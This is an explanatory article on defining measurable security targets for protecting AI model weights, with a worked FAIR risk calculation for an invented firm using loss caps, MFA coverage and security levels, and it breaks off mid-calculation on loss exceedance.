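# Measurable security targets for AI systems: caps on expected loss, authentication requirements and security levels

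## What a security metric for an AI system consists of

A security metric is a defined measure of how far an organisation meets a security goal. Nobody can check the goal "our model is secure", because it doesn't specify an attacker, a quantity or the point at which the claim would become false. A metric supplies the quantity, and a threshold is the value at which the target passes or fails. US federal agencies have had official guidance on such metrics since before 2008, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, revised it (Route Fifty, *NIST revises guidelines for IT security metrics*, 2008). An AI organisation can use the same method, but it has to be clear about what it is protecting.

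### What there is to steal

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Weights are at least well defined, because they are stored in files on machines that the organisation can list.

Algorithmic insights have less clear boundaries. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The study counts 44 ways of attacking it. There is also training data, which may include personal records, trade secrets or licensed material, and user data, meaning what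 customers type in, what the model returns and any logs of both.

Attackers do not always need to break in to copy a model or obtain some of its training data. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes three other methods. In model extraction, someone with ordinary query access collects a model's outputs and uses them to duplicate its functionality or core properties. In training data extraction, the attacker recovers chunks of the training set from the model itself. The third method, which is much older, is tricking an employee into giving up a password and using it to take the weights.

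Security practitioners classify possible harms by which of three properties they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and systems can read an asset. Integrity means that nobody changes the data or the system's behaviour without authorisation. Availability means that authorised users can use the system when they need it.

A confidentiality loss is the harm that follows when someone unauthorised obtains weights, data or other secrets, for example by theft. Such a breach can also compromise the system's other security properties. An attacker who knows a model in detail can usually manipulate its outputs more successfully, as Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) note in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS. A firm that counts only lost sales after a theft of weights therefore probably underestimates its loss.

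### From a goal to a target in five fields

Take an invented firm that hosts one valuable proprietary model. It wants the weights to stay confidential, and its managers have proposed a cap of $5 million a year on the loss they will accept from a breach. So far that is a wish with a number attached. To turn it into a target, the firm has to fill in five fields:

- **Asset:** what exactly is the firm protecting?
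- **Attacker:** against whom?
- **Measure:** what does the firm count, estimate or classify?
- **Threshold:** which value separates a pass from a fail?
- **Evidence:** what would someone else look at to confirm the value?

"Our model is secure" specifies none of the five parts. The firm's goal can be turned into at least three quite different targets that do. One is a cap on expected annual loss, the average loss per year. Another requires multi-factor authentication (MFA), which is proof of identity by at least two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a hardware key. A third uses RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, a scale on which each level stands for a class of attacker that the system can probably withstand.

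| Field | Loss cap | MFA requirement | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | The model's weights | Every account that can read the weights | Every system that stores or runs the weights |
| Attacker | Anyone who might try within a year | Someone who holds a stolen password | The class of attacker that the chosen level names |
| Measure | Expected annual loss in dollars | Whether each account demands MFA | The level that the systems reach |
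| Threshold | At most $5 million | All accounts, without exception | At least SL3, for example |
| Evidence | Written estimates of frequency and cost, with their sources | Access settings and login records | An assessment against the level's requirements, and attack tests |

A system can meet one of these targets and miss the others. For example, every account might require two-factor authentication while the expected loss stays far above the cap, because the most likely thief is an employee who logs in with valid credentials.

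The five fields are a shortened version of a longer form in NIST's current guidance. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (SP 800-55, Volume 1; Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) recommends that an organisation record each measure's goal, scope, formula, target and supporting evidence. It also recommends recording the date, how often someone collects the data, and who is responsible. To avoid a conflict of interest, it advises that the person who collects the information should not be the person who owns it, where possible. This would help a firm avoid having engineers assess their own access controls, for example.

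Their form has no separate field for the attacker, and for weights I would not leave it out. <br>

Calling an AI system "secure" means little until the firm has specified the attacker, because an attacker looks for a weak spot and exploits it repeatedly, whereas accidents happen at some rate by chance. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that would occur by chance once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who controls what leads to it.

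### Which arithmetic the scale allows

The three targets use different kinds of value. Expected annual loss is a quantitative metric, a number on a scale that allows arithmetic. The MFA requirement is a categorical metric with two classes, met and not met. A security level is also a class, but the classes are ordered, so the scale is ordinal. Schroeder and colleagues explain these differences using a scheme that S. S. Stevens published in 1946. The security examples below supplement theirs.

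| Scale | What a value expresses | What one may do with it | Security example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Membership of a class | Count cases, find the commonest | MFA on or off |
| Ordinal | Rank | Also take medians and percentiles | SL1 to SL5 |
| Interval | Equal steps, no true zero | Also take means and standard deviations | The calendar date of a patch |
| Ratio | Equal steps from a true zero | Add, subtract, multiply and divide | Dollars lost, accounts covered |

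The digits in security levels only rank the levels, so they can't be multiplied or averaged as dollar losses can. SL4 is not twice SL2, and the average of an SL2 system and an SL4 system is not SL3. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about maturity models, in which the 3 of "level 3" stands for a set of qualities and has no numerical value.

The steps between levels also differ in size. Of the levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose for algorithmic insights, the two lowest mostly extend ordinary company security. The two highest could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff and limits on travel, and some of those measures might take years of preparation and help from a government. A manager who reports that the firm has "moved up one level" therefore tells us very little about the effort or the gain without specifying which level.

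Taking the lowest value is still useful, because security levels are ordered. If the firm keeps copies of its weights on three systems, two at SL4 and one at SL2, the weights are protected only to SL2, because the thief will choose the copy on that system.

Schroeder and colleagues use "measure" only for true numbers, not for nominal or ordinal results. They define a metric more broadly, as measures and other assessment results used to track progress against a set target, so a yes-or-no requirement can be a metric without being a measure. In the five fields, "measure" has its everyday sense and covers true numbers as well as nominal and ordinal results.

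### Expected value

Dollars allow the multiplication and addition on which the loss cap rests. An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with figures chosen only for easy arithmetic, that the firm faces a 10 percent chance each year of one theft that would cost it $40 million:

- No theft: 0.90 × $0 = $0
- One theft: 0.10 × $40 million = $4 million

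A firm can meet its cap on expected annual loss and still risk a much larger loss in a single year. If it loses $40 million one year in ten and nothing in the others, its expected annual loss is $4 million. A 1 percent annual chance of losing $400 million gives the same average, but a loss that size might well end the firm. For this reason, Poretschkin and colleagues ask assessors to look beyond the average, for instance at a worst case.

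A more basic doubt is whether past data can support the 10 percent. Qi and colleagues argue that past data are a poor guide to attacks because adversaries keep changing their methods, and that security work therefore tends to prefer worst-case reasoning to probabilities. The loss cap can still be useful, but the probability used in the calculation is a judgement. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a model that splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, breaks that judgement into smaller ones that people can debate separately.

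### Measures of outcomes and measures of controls

The loss cap concerns an outcome, namely money lost. The MFA requirement concerns a control, a safeguard that ought to make the outcome less likely. Schroeder and colleagues divide the ground more finely, into four types:

- Implementation measures track whether controls are in place, such as the percentage of systems with current patches.
- Effectiveness measures track whether the controls work, such as the share of incidents that badly configured access controls caused over five years.
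- Efficiency measures track speed, such as the average time to respond to an incident.
- Impact measures track consequences for the organisation, such as the cost of security incidents or fines.

The firm cares about outcomes, but thefts of weights are too rare for a count of them to be its only metric. At the 10 percent annual chance assumed above, the firm would get through three years without a theft 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so three years without one would barely distinguish it from a much safer firm. The firm might also miss a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

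Controls already provide plenty of data. If 50 accounts can read the weights and 49 require MFA, coverage is 98 percent, a ratio-scale number that the firm can chart from month to month. But 98 percent is a poor pass mark because an attacker needs only the one account without MFA, so the threshold in the table is "all accounts". The percentage still shows how much work remains.

A metric for a security control can improve while security does not. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a badly designed phishing test, in which a company sends its own staff fake phishing emails to see who responds. If the fakes are easy to spot, the score can improve while the company learns less about how its staff would handle a well-made one. A metric can also be accurate but irrelevant. If the owner of a public website mainly wants it to stay online, the average number of port scans a day (automated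 probes for open network connections) doesn't measure whether it does.

### What makes a measure usable

Schroeder and colleagues list seven characteristics of a sound security measure:

- **Accuracy:** the data fit the security objective under evaluation.
- **Numeric precision:** the values are real numbers.
- **Correctness:** collection follows a specification set in advance.
- **Consistency:** the result does not depend on who does the measuring.
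- **Time-based reference:** the data have a fixed point in time.
- **Replicability:** a repeat under identical conditions gives the same result.
- **Unit-based standardisation:** the data come in standard units and formats.

The count of accounts with MFA does well on nearly all of these criteria. Two engineers who read the same settings on the same day should get the same count. It is weaker on accuracy because it measures only part of the goal of keeping weights confidential. The expected loss has a clear unit and can have a clear date, but it is less consistent because two competent analysts may disagree about the chance of a theft by a factor of ten, which changes the result. A security level is inherently not numerically precise, and its consistency depends on how much the assessor has to rely on judgment.

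Schroeder and colleagues accept that qualitative assessment may be the best option when a question matters but has no measurable number, and they expect most organisations to mix the types. This is more permissive than a strict reading of the list, which would leave the firm with only one acceptable target, the least ambitious.

Poretschkin and colleagues require assessors to define target intervals (ranges of acceptable values) for quantitative metrics and to show that each interval suits the application. Where no number fits the objective, they allow purely qualitative criteria. They set no universal thresholds because, they argue, a minimum suitable for one application would be too lax or too strict for another.

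Two parts of the catalogue come close to the firm's case. For risks to integrity and availability, the assessor should estimate the expected damage over the application's lifetime, or the annual average if its use is open-ended, and justify the threshold values. For business secrets, which can include the model itself if it gives its operator a competitive advantage, the criteria should cover the cost of disclosure and the harm to competitiveness, with target intervals for any quantitative criteria.

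The firm's cap is an interval of this kind, from zero to $5 million. By the catalogue's standard, the firm must still justify setting the upper end at $5 million rather than $2 million or $20 million. An assessor would not accept "The board was comfortable with it" as a justification.

All three of the firm's targets concern weights. The firm could meet them all even if an engineer explained a training method to a friend at a rival company, and it is not obvious what number would measure that kind of leak. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, tell developers both to set risk-tolerance thresholds and to track important risks that they cannot yet measure. For the firm, that means listing the leak of algorithmic insights in its risk records with the measure field empty, so that nobody assumes that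 meeting the weight targets makes everything else secure.

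## Estimating the expected loss from a confidentiality breach with FAIR

The invented firm can use FAIR to estimate the expected annual loss that its cap limits. Jack Jones developed the model, and its main white paper dates from 2005. The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, first published a taxonomy of FAIR's factors in 2009. Its *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* contains a full procedure. The most recent definitions are in *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a ten-page reference from the FAIR Institute, the membership body that promotes the model.

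The FAIR Institute defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The arithmetic for the average comes down to five lines:

- Threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action
- Susceptibility = probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength
- Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
- Mean loss magnitude = mean primary loss + (share of events with secondary loss × mean secondary loss)
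- Expected annual loss = loss event frequency × mean loss magnitude

The Open Group advises analysts to work at the highest level that gives a usefully precise answer. A company that loses laptops every year can count them and skip the first three lines. A firm with one AI model and no recorded theft has to work from the lower factors, because it has no thefts to count. The Open Group also calls susceptibility "vulnerability".

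### Defining the scenario

The analysis begins with a measurable loss. The Open Group asks analysts to identify the party that bears the loss, the asset, the attacker, the attempted act and the loss event. In the scenario for the invented firm with the $5 million cap, outside criminals copy the weights of the firm's model, and the firm bears the loss.

Attackers who differ a lot in capability, method or frequency need separate scenarios. For example, an engineer who already has access to the weights and a foreign intelligence service each need their own. Expected losses add, so the firm can sum them across scenarios. The estimate below covers only outside criminals, so the firm must add the other scenarios before comparing the total with a cap that covers every attacker.

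The Open Group requires a loss event to be observable, so it treats a theft as only a threat event until someone notices it. This rule suits weights badly because a firm with poor monitoring would get a lower estimate than a firm with good monitoring, although both would lose customers if a rival had a copy. The FAIR Institute's definition is based on harm to the asset and doesn't require the event to be observable. The example follows that definition and counts a theft whether or not anyone detects it.

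### How often criminals try

Contact frequency is how often an attacker gets into a position to act against the asset. Probability of action is the chance that the attacker then does so. According to the FAIR Institute, a rational attacker's decision depends on how valuable the asset looks, how much effort the attack would take and how risky it seems.

Suppose criminals obtain a working staff password ten times a year and use it to try to steal the weights a quarter of the time. That makes 2.5 attempts a year through stolen credentials. Other routes, such as unpatched software or a compromised supplier, bring 30 contacts a year, and 5 percent of these lead to an attempt, which adds 1.5 attempts a year. The calculation keeps stolen credentials separate from the other routes because the firm's defences against them differ.

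The firm must also define an attempt and use the same definition for both frequency and susceptibility. If it counted every automated password guess as an attempt, the frequency would be in the thousands and the susceptibility would have to fall in proportion. An analyst who takes the frequency from a login server and the susceptibility from a test of determined intruders will get an estimate that is far too high.

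### How often they succeed

FAIR puts attackers and defences on one scale. Threat capability is an attacker's percentile among all attackers, and resistance strength is the highest percentile that the defences can hold off. Both are uncertain, so the analyst gives a range for each. Susceptibility is the probability that a random draw from the threat capability range exceeds a random draw from the resistance strength range.

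Suppose the firm's analysts place criminals with stolen passwords between the 40th and 90th percentiles, and the defences on that route between the 84th and 90th, with every value in each range equally likely. The defences then hold up to the 87th percentile on average. The attackers' range spans 50 percentile points, 3 of which lie above the 87th, so the susceptibility is 6 percent. For the other routes, the analysts place the defences between the 88th and 90th percentiles, and the same calculation gives 1 point in 50, or 2 percent.

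Nobody has ranked all attackers, so these percentiles are guesses. The FAIR Institute itself calls threat capability an abstract measurement rather than an empirical one. The Open Group also allows a firm to estimate directly what share of attempts succeed. If testers with stolen passwords reached the weights in 3 of 50 realistic attempts, the firm would have evidence for its 6 percent estimate, but with so few attempts the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 17 percent.

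### What one theft costs

Primary loss results directly from the theft. Secondary loss results from the reactions of others, such as customers, regulators or investors, and does not occur every time. The FAIR Institute sorts both into six forms of loss. The amounts below are invented averages for the firm.

| Form of loss | What it means for stolen weights | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
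| Productivity | Engineers drop other work to check systems | $1 million | |
| Response | Investigators, lawyers, new access arrangements | $3 million | |
| Replacement | Nothing, since the firm still has its own copy | $0 | |
| Competitive advantage | Customers lost to whoever runs the copy | | $16 million |
| Reputation | Customers who no longer trust the firm | | $2 million |
| Fines and judgments | Penalties and settlements | | $2 million |
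| Total | | $4 million | $20 million |

If secondary loss follows 80 percent of thefts, the mean cost of a theft is $4 million + 0.8 × $20 million = $20 million.

These are losses to the firm only. The Open Group defines secondary loss as what outsiders' reactions cost the firm, excluding what the event cost the outsiders. If criminals used the stolen model to defraud thousands of people, the victims' losses would enter the table only to the extent that a court or regulator charged them to the firm. A dollar cap based on this analysis will not cover other harm to the public. The FAIR Institute notes that FAIR can also use non-financial units, so a developer concerned about that harm could run a second analysis in those units.

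### Putting a value on the weights

Lost competitive advantage accounts for $16 million of the $20 million. The FAIR Institute puts the loss of intellectual property in this category, and its *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) includes a more detailed loss model with a category for proprietary data. Neither gives a figure for model weights, so the firm has to derive one.

Retraining cost is the easiest to document because the firm has the bills for computing, data and staff. But the firm still has the file after a theft, so this cost measures what the thief saves. Retraining becomes a loss to the firm only if the theft makes it train a successor earlier than planned.

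Lost revenue, minus what the firm would have spent on serving the lost customers, is closer to the real damage. Suppose that after a mid-year theft, a competitor with the copy at first takes $2 million a month of the firm's margin. Other competitors are catching up, so the firm's advantage would have shrunk to nothing over 16 months even without the theft. If the monthly loss falls in a straight line to zero over that period, the total is half of 16 × $2 million, or $16 million.

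If the same theft happened eight months later, the monthly loss would start at $1 million and fall steadily to zero over eight months, for a total of $4 million. Halving the lead cuts this loss by three quarters because it halves both the starting monthly loss and its duration. With $4 million in place of $16 million in the table, the mean cost of a theft drops to $10.4 million. A firm that keeps using last year's valuation without releasing a better model will therefore overstate its expected loss, perhaps badly, and a new release can immediately raise the figure again.

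Retraining cost is still a useful check. No competitor would pay a thief more than the cost of training an equal model plus the value of the time saved. If a competitor could build one for $5 million in three months, 16 months was too high an estimate of the lead.

### The estimate and the simulation

With these inputs the average takes four lines:

- Stolen credentials: 2.5 attempts × 0.06 = 0.15 thefts a year
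- Other routes: 1.5 attempts × 0.02 = 0.03 thefts a year
- Loss event frequency: 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 thefts a year, or one in five to six years
- Expected annual loss: 0.18 × $20 million = $3.6 million

They replace the 10 percent and the $40 million that served earlier to explain expected value.

So far a pocket calculator is enough. Analysts who use FAIR nevertheless run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays through a large number of imaginary years with random draws, because they also want to know how much the loss varies. For the firm, one round of the loop goes as follows:

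1. Draw a value for each uncertain input, such as the yearly rate of attempts, from the range that the experts gave.
2. For each route, draw the number of attempts in this year. A Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events at a steady average rate, is a common choice.
3. For each attempt, draw a threat capability and a resistance strength. If the capability is greater, the attempt becomes a theft.
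4. For each theft, draw an amount for every form of primary loss and add them up.
5. Draw whether outsiders react, with a chance of 80 percent. If they do, draw the secondary losses and add them.
6. Store the total for the year and return to step 1.

The average of the stored totals is the expected annual loss. Sorting the totals by size also shows how often the loss exceeds any given amount. With the rates fixed at the values above, about 84 percent of the simulated years contain no theft.

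The number of rounds matters more than usual here because thefts are rare. Even if every theft cost exactly $20 million, the average annual loss would have a standard error of about $270,000 after 1,000 simulated years and about $27,000 after 100,000.

### Where the inputs come from

The FAIR Institute does not prescribe a data source or a statistical distribution. For a firm with no history of thefts, most inputs start as expert judgement, and experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The Open Group addresses this with calibration, a method it takes largely from the writer Douglas Hubbard. The expert starts with an absurdly wide range, such as 0 to 1,000 attempts a year, and narrows it until they are 90% confident that it contains the true value.

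The expert then tests the range by choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the true value lies inside the range, and the other pays $1,000 if a spun wheel lands on a marked 90 percent of its area. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90 percent sure of the range and should widen it, while one who prefers to bet on the range has made it wider than necessary. The range fits when the expert has no preference. The same test can check each end of the range separately, with 95 percent of the wheel marked instead of 90.

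When an expert cannot estimate a number directly, breaking it into parts that are easier to estimate can help. In the Open Group's example, someone who doesn't know how many plays Shakespeare wrote can guess that he had 10 to 30 productive years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. The firm did the same when it split attempts into the number of working passwords obtained and the share of them that criminals use against the weights. The number of passwords can be estimated partly from records, such as alerts about leaked passwords and blocked logins. The Open Group prefers records to opinion wherever they exist, and it requires analysts to write down the source and reasoning behind every estimate.

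Insurance claims can help estimate the costs that a theft of weights shares with other breaches, mainly investigation, legal work and settlements, but they are little help in estimating the $16 million. Insurers' prices are even weaker evidence, if an old complaint holds. In *Modelling cyber risk*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net from before the EU's data protection regulation applied, Osborn quoted John Elbl of the catastrophe-modelling firm Air as saying that many underwriters simply named a price without doing any underwriting.

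Peters and Eian (2026) observe in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* that insurance research has also paid more attention to the cost of incidents than to their likelihood, which is still judged largely qualitatively. They tried to estimate frequency from data instead. Both work at Mnemonic, a Norwegian security company that monitors its clients' computers, and they had 12 weeks of monitoring data on 110,924 machines at 23 organisations. A machine-learning model used each machine's behaviour, weaknesses, safeguards and threats in one week to predict whether it would be involved in a security incident the next week.

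The model ranked machines well. Given one machine that later had an incident and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher score about 90 percent of the time. Its probabilities were about right on average, though clearly worse in one test period. The accuracy of 99.87 percent means little, because only 0.134 percent of observations involved an incident and a program that always predicted "no incident" would have scored the same. The best single predictor was whether the machine had had an incident the week before.

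A firm with 50 machines like those in the data would expect about 3.5 incident reports a year (50 × 52 × 0.00134). This is a count of incident reports, not stolen models, so it is closer to the firm's four attempts than to its 0.18 thefts. Peters and Eian warn that some of their cases may not have been real compromises, and that their monitoring may have missed others. They also leave out the cost of an incident. The method could give the firm a better threat event frequency, but the firm would still have to judge how many such incidents end with the weights being stolen.

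### Versions of FAIR for AI

FAIR-AIR, an adaptation of FAIR to AI risk, starts from the position of a company that buys AI from others. According to the FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier*, it sorts the cost of a supplier's failure into legal liability, lost operations and lost intellectual property. Two items in the third group come close to a valuation of model weights: the cost of researching and developing the leaked data, and the long-term revenue lost if a competitor obtains proprietary algorithms. A firm that adds the two may count some of the loss twice, because it expected to recover its research spending through that same revenue.

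Lebo's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* describes five steps for generative AI. The first is to recognise how it exposes a company to risk, and the last is to choose a treatment. The sample result is a 5 percent chance that employees leak sensitive information through a language model within a year, at a cost of $5 million, which gives an expected annual loss of $250,000. This example shows the form a finished statement should take, but it includes no evidence for the 5 percent.

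Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, works through the calculation in more detail. In the scenario, criminals poison the data of an AI system that ranks people, so the example concerns integrity more than confidentiality. Fines for privacy violations and discrimination count as secondary loss, while poor accuracy or robustness lowers the resistance strength. The inputs are 1 to 10 attempts a year (most likely 5), an attacker far stronger than the defences, and a few thousand dollars for each form of loss. A simulation of 1,000 rounds gives an expected annual loss of $55,884.

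One can check that figure by hand with a standard formula Enríquez cites for the average of a range, which adds the minimum, four times the most likely value and the maximum, then divides by six. This gives 5.17 attempts, nearly all successful, at an average cost of $10,833 each, or about $56,000 in total. The simulation also gives the spread around the average, with losses below $30,743 in a tenth of the simulated years and above $87,879 in another tenth.

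The "value at risk" in the title is less convincing. Enríquez removes the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated years, takes the 95th percentile of the rest, and presents the result, $81,589, as the worst annual loss at that confidence level. In the full set of years, this figure is at about the 86th percentile, so losses would be higher in roughly one year in seven. A firm that wants a figure for bad years needs one calculated with the upper tail included.

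The FAIR Institute's account of FAIR-AIR mentions no comparison of estimated losses with actual ones. Enríquez offers none either, and the numbers in that paper are illustrations. Both works can help a firm list the kinds of loss that belong in an AI scenario, but they give it no reason to trust the estimated total.

### How far to trust the result

The most obvious difficulty is the shortage of recorded thefts. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 133 incidents that a public database collected between May and November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain problems for 7. The remaining six categories, one of which includes model theft, accounted for nine in total. The true number of thefts might be higher, since a company whose weights are stolen has reason not to disclose it, but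 an analyst can't estimate a rate from unreported thefts.

*MAGIC A Method for Assessing Cyber Incidents Occurrence* objects that, without such records, the experts' minimum, maximum and most likely values are often subjective. Bankers made the same complaint years ago. Rohan Amin, then chief information security officer at JP Morgan, told Osborn that an estimate of the loss from a cyber event was "at best, a guess". Even so, banks used FAIR more than any other method at the time.

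FAIR's defenders accept that its inputs are judgements, but argue that the model at least makes them explicit. When two analysts disagree about a result, the Open Group tells them to compare their assumptions first. If they still disagree, they should estimate the factors one level down in the model, where they may agree, or run the analysis with both values to see whether the difference matters. This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and better than a manager's unexplained "high risk", but it doesn't make the estimate right. Two analysts can agree on a susceptibility of 6 percent and both be wrong, and only comparing many forecasts with later events would reveal the error.

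False precision is the more practical danger, and the firm's figure of $3.6 million is an example. The Open Group's rule is that a result should have no more significant digits than the least precise input. Since 6 percent and 2 percent have one digit each, the firm should report "about $4 million". The $3.6 million figure makes the arithmetic easier to follow, but it should not go to the board without a range.

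Suppose the experts' 90 percent ranges for the credential route are 1 to 5 attempts a year, a susceptibility of 2 to 13 percent, and an average cost per theft of $5 million to $50 million. If each follows a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards high values, the means are close to the firm's inputs and the expected annual loss on this route is about $3 million. But the 90 percent range around that estimate runs from about $0.3 million to $10 million, and the chance that the expected loss from this route alone exceeds the $5 million cap is roughly one in six.

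The result can also depend on a difference of four percentile points on an imaginary scale of attackers, which no expert can judge. Lowering the bottom of the resistance range for stolen credentials from the 84th percentile to the 80th raises susceptibility on that route from 6 to 10 percent and the expected annual loss from $3.6 million to $5.6 million, which moves the firm from below its cap to above it. For this reason I would estimate susceptibility from attack tests wherever possible, even small ones, and use the percentiles only as a last resort.

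Two of the Open Group's labels add information that even a good range leaves out. An estimate is "fragile" if the loss frequency is low only because a single safeguard works, and "unstable" if the frequency is low only because few people attempt a breach. Estimates for theft by an administrator with full access are typically unstable. A board that sees only the dollar figure would not know that either label applies.

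The remaining objection is to the assumption of independence. The Open Group's procedure treats the risk factors as "independently identically distributed". A number of attempts and a sum of money can't literally be identically distributed, so in effect the phrase means that the analyst may sample each factor separately. Whether this matters depends on which factors are correlated. If fines and reputational damage tend to occur together, the average total loss stays the same, because it is the sum of their averages either way, but losses in bad years are larger. Peters and Eian found such clustering among machines, with the number of incidents varying far more from week to week than it would if incidents on different machines were independent. They warn that assuming independence may understate the risk of extreme outcomes.

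When success and cost rise together, the average loss changes too. Suppose the firm faces an ordinary gang in half of all years and a skilled one in the other half. The ordinary gang manages 0.06 thefts a year at $10 million each, and the skilled gang 0.30 thefts a year at $30 million each. Averaged over the two gangs, the figures are 0.18 thefts a year and $20 million per theft, as before, and multiplying them gives $3.6 million. But the expected annual loss is half of 0.06 × $10 million plus half of 0.30 × $30 million, or $4.8 million. The formula still holds if the cost is averaged over thefts instead of gangs. The skilled gang commits most of the thefts, so the average theft costs nearly $27 million.

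A Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it depends on, can represent this by giving a probability for every combination of their values. In the example, "skill of the gang" would have arrows to both success and cost. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider FAIR the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk, but note that some FAIR-style models miss such dependencies. They also say that FAIR and similar frameworks assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and do not account for AI systems that attack on their own. The FAIR Institute's definition of an attacker does include technological ones, so the factors can accommodate an AI system, but a firm would have no stable basis for the numbers and would have to revise them often.

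Wang, Neil and Fenton (2020), in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, rebuilt all of FAIR as a Bayesian network. Their main complaint was that the version of FAIR they examined accepted only triangular distributions, which have a fixed lowest and highest value, and used stored results as a shortcut in its calculations. They compared both versions with a plain simulation of a million samples. Both agreed with the simulation in ordinary cases, but the network came closer when the inputs had long tails. They also extended the network to represent the stages of an attack and the moves of attacker and defender.

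The FAIR Institute now leaves the choice of distribution open, so the complaint about triangular distributions applies to particular software and no longer to the model. The comparison tested only whether the network reproduces FAIR's arithmetic, which a method can do perfectly even with wrong inputs. A network also requires more probabilities than FAIR, since each one depends on the state of other variables, and Jackson and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated values for them. In cybersecurity, people usually build these networks by hand because the data to learn them automatically are often missing, according to *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026). For the invented firm, it is easier to split the scenario by type of gang, as in the example above, and add the results.

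## Setting the cap on expected loss

The firm's estimate of $3.6 million a year is below its cap of $5 million, so it nominally passes. How meaningful that is depends on why the managers chose $5 million and exactly what the cap limits.

### Where the number comes from

Suppose the firm earns $40 million a year before tax, investors value it at $400 million, and it could lose $100 million in one year without running out of money. Its managers could derive a cap from several of its figures.

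The capital a firm can afford to lose is its least flexible constraint, because the firm closes if it loses more. A single bad year can exceed that amount even when the average annual loss is low. A firm that bases its cap on its capital should therefore limit the chance of a very large loss, for instance to 1 percent a year for losses above $100 million.

The firm's insurance policy is another source for this amount. Suppose the policy pays the part of each theft's cost between $5 million and $25 million. The board might decide that a theft should rarely cost more than $25 million, the point where coverage ends. That figure is easy to document, but it reflects what an insurer was willing to sell, and a firm with a smaller policy isn't necessarily less able to bear a loss.

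A loss is financially material if knowing about it would change a reasonable investor's decisions. Auditors often start with a threshold of about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which is $2 million here. Managers can use this figure to identify which thefts they would have to explain, but not to determine how much loss they can bear.

Risk appetite is the loss a board will accept in return for what an activity earns. If the model brings in a margin of $50 million a year and the board accepts losing a tenth of it to theft, the cap is $5 million a year. This treats theft as a running cost and compares it with running income, so an average is the right measure.

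| Source of the cap | Figure for the firm | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $100 million | The loss in one bad year |
| Insurance | $25 million | The cost of one theft |
| Materiality | $2 million | The cost of one theft |
| Risk appetite | $5 million | The average loss per year |

Only the risk appetite argument supports the cap that the managers proposed. A firm that applies its materiality figure to expected annual loss confuses the cost of one event with a yearly average, and the two can differ by a factor of five or more when thefts are rare. Choosing a tenth is still a judgement, but an assessor can now ask why the board did not choose a twentieth.

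### Wording the cap

"At most $5 million" still allows several readings, and some of them are much easier to satisfy than others.

Suppose that, besides the $3.6 million from outside criminals, the firm expects to lose $3 million a year to its own staff and $4 million to foreign intelligence services. If the cap applies to each scenario separately, the firm meets it in all three and still expects to lose $10.6 million a year. Its analysts could even make a failing scenario pass by splitting it in two. A cap on the total prevents this but gives them a reason to leave scenarios out, so the target should list the scenarios that the total must include.

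The firm must also choose between the mean and a percentile. The 95th percentile is the amount that the yearly loss stays at or below in 95 percent of years. Unlike expected losses, percentiles don't add up across scenarios. If two independent scenarios each have a 4 percent chance a year of a $40 million loss, the 95th percentile is zero for each of them. But at least one of the losses occurs in 7.8 percent of years, so the 95th percentile of the total is $40 million. A firm that reports percentiles only for individual scenarios could miss this combined risk.

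A cap on a low percentile of annual loss doesn't limit the size of rare losses. About 84 percent of the firm's years contain no theft, so its 80th percentile loss is zero whether a theft costs $1 million or $1 billion. A cap on the loss "in a typical year" has the same problem.

Finally, the cap can apply to losses before or after insurance. The loss after insurance matters to the firm's creditors, but a firm can lower it by buying a larger policy without making its weights any harder to steal. The loss before insurance is therefore the better measure for a confidentiality target.

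### Reading a loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance that the firm loses more than any given amount of money in a year. An analyst can draw it from the simulated years of a FAIR analysis. If 150 out of 10,000 simulated years end with a loss above $50 million, the curve's value at $50 million is 1.5 percent.

The firm's cost table gives an average of $20 million per theft, but a curve also requires the spread around that average. Suppose the cost of a theft follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Two numbers define it: the median cost, and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm. With a median of $5 million and a sigma of 1.665, the average stays where it was:

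- Mean cost = median × e^(sigma² ÷ 2) = $5 million × e^1.386 = about $20 million

Half of all thefts then cost less than $5 million, perhaps because the thief can't find a buyer or run the model. A few thefts cost far more, which makes the mean four times the median.

The chance of a theft that costs more than $100 million takes three steps:

- ln(100 ÷ 5) ÷ 1.665 = 1.80, so $100 million lies 1.80 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale
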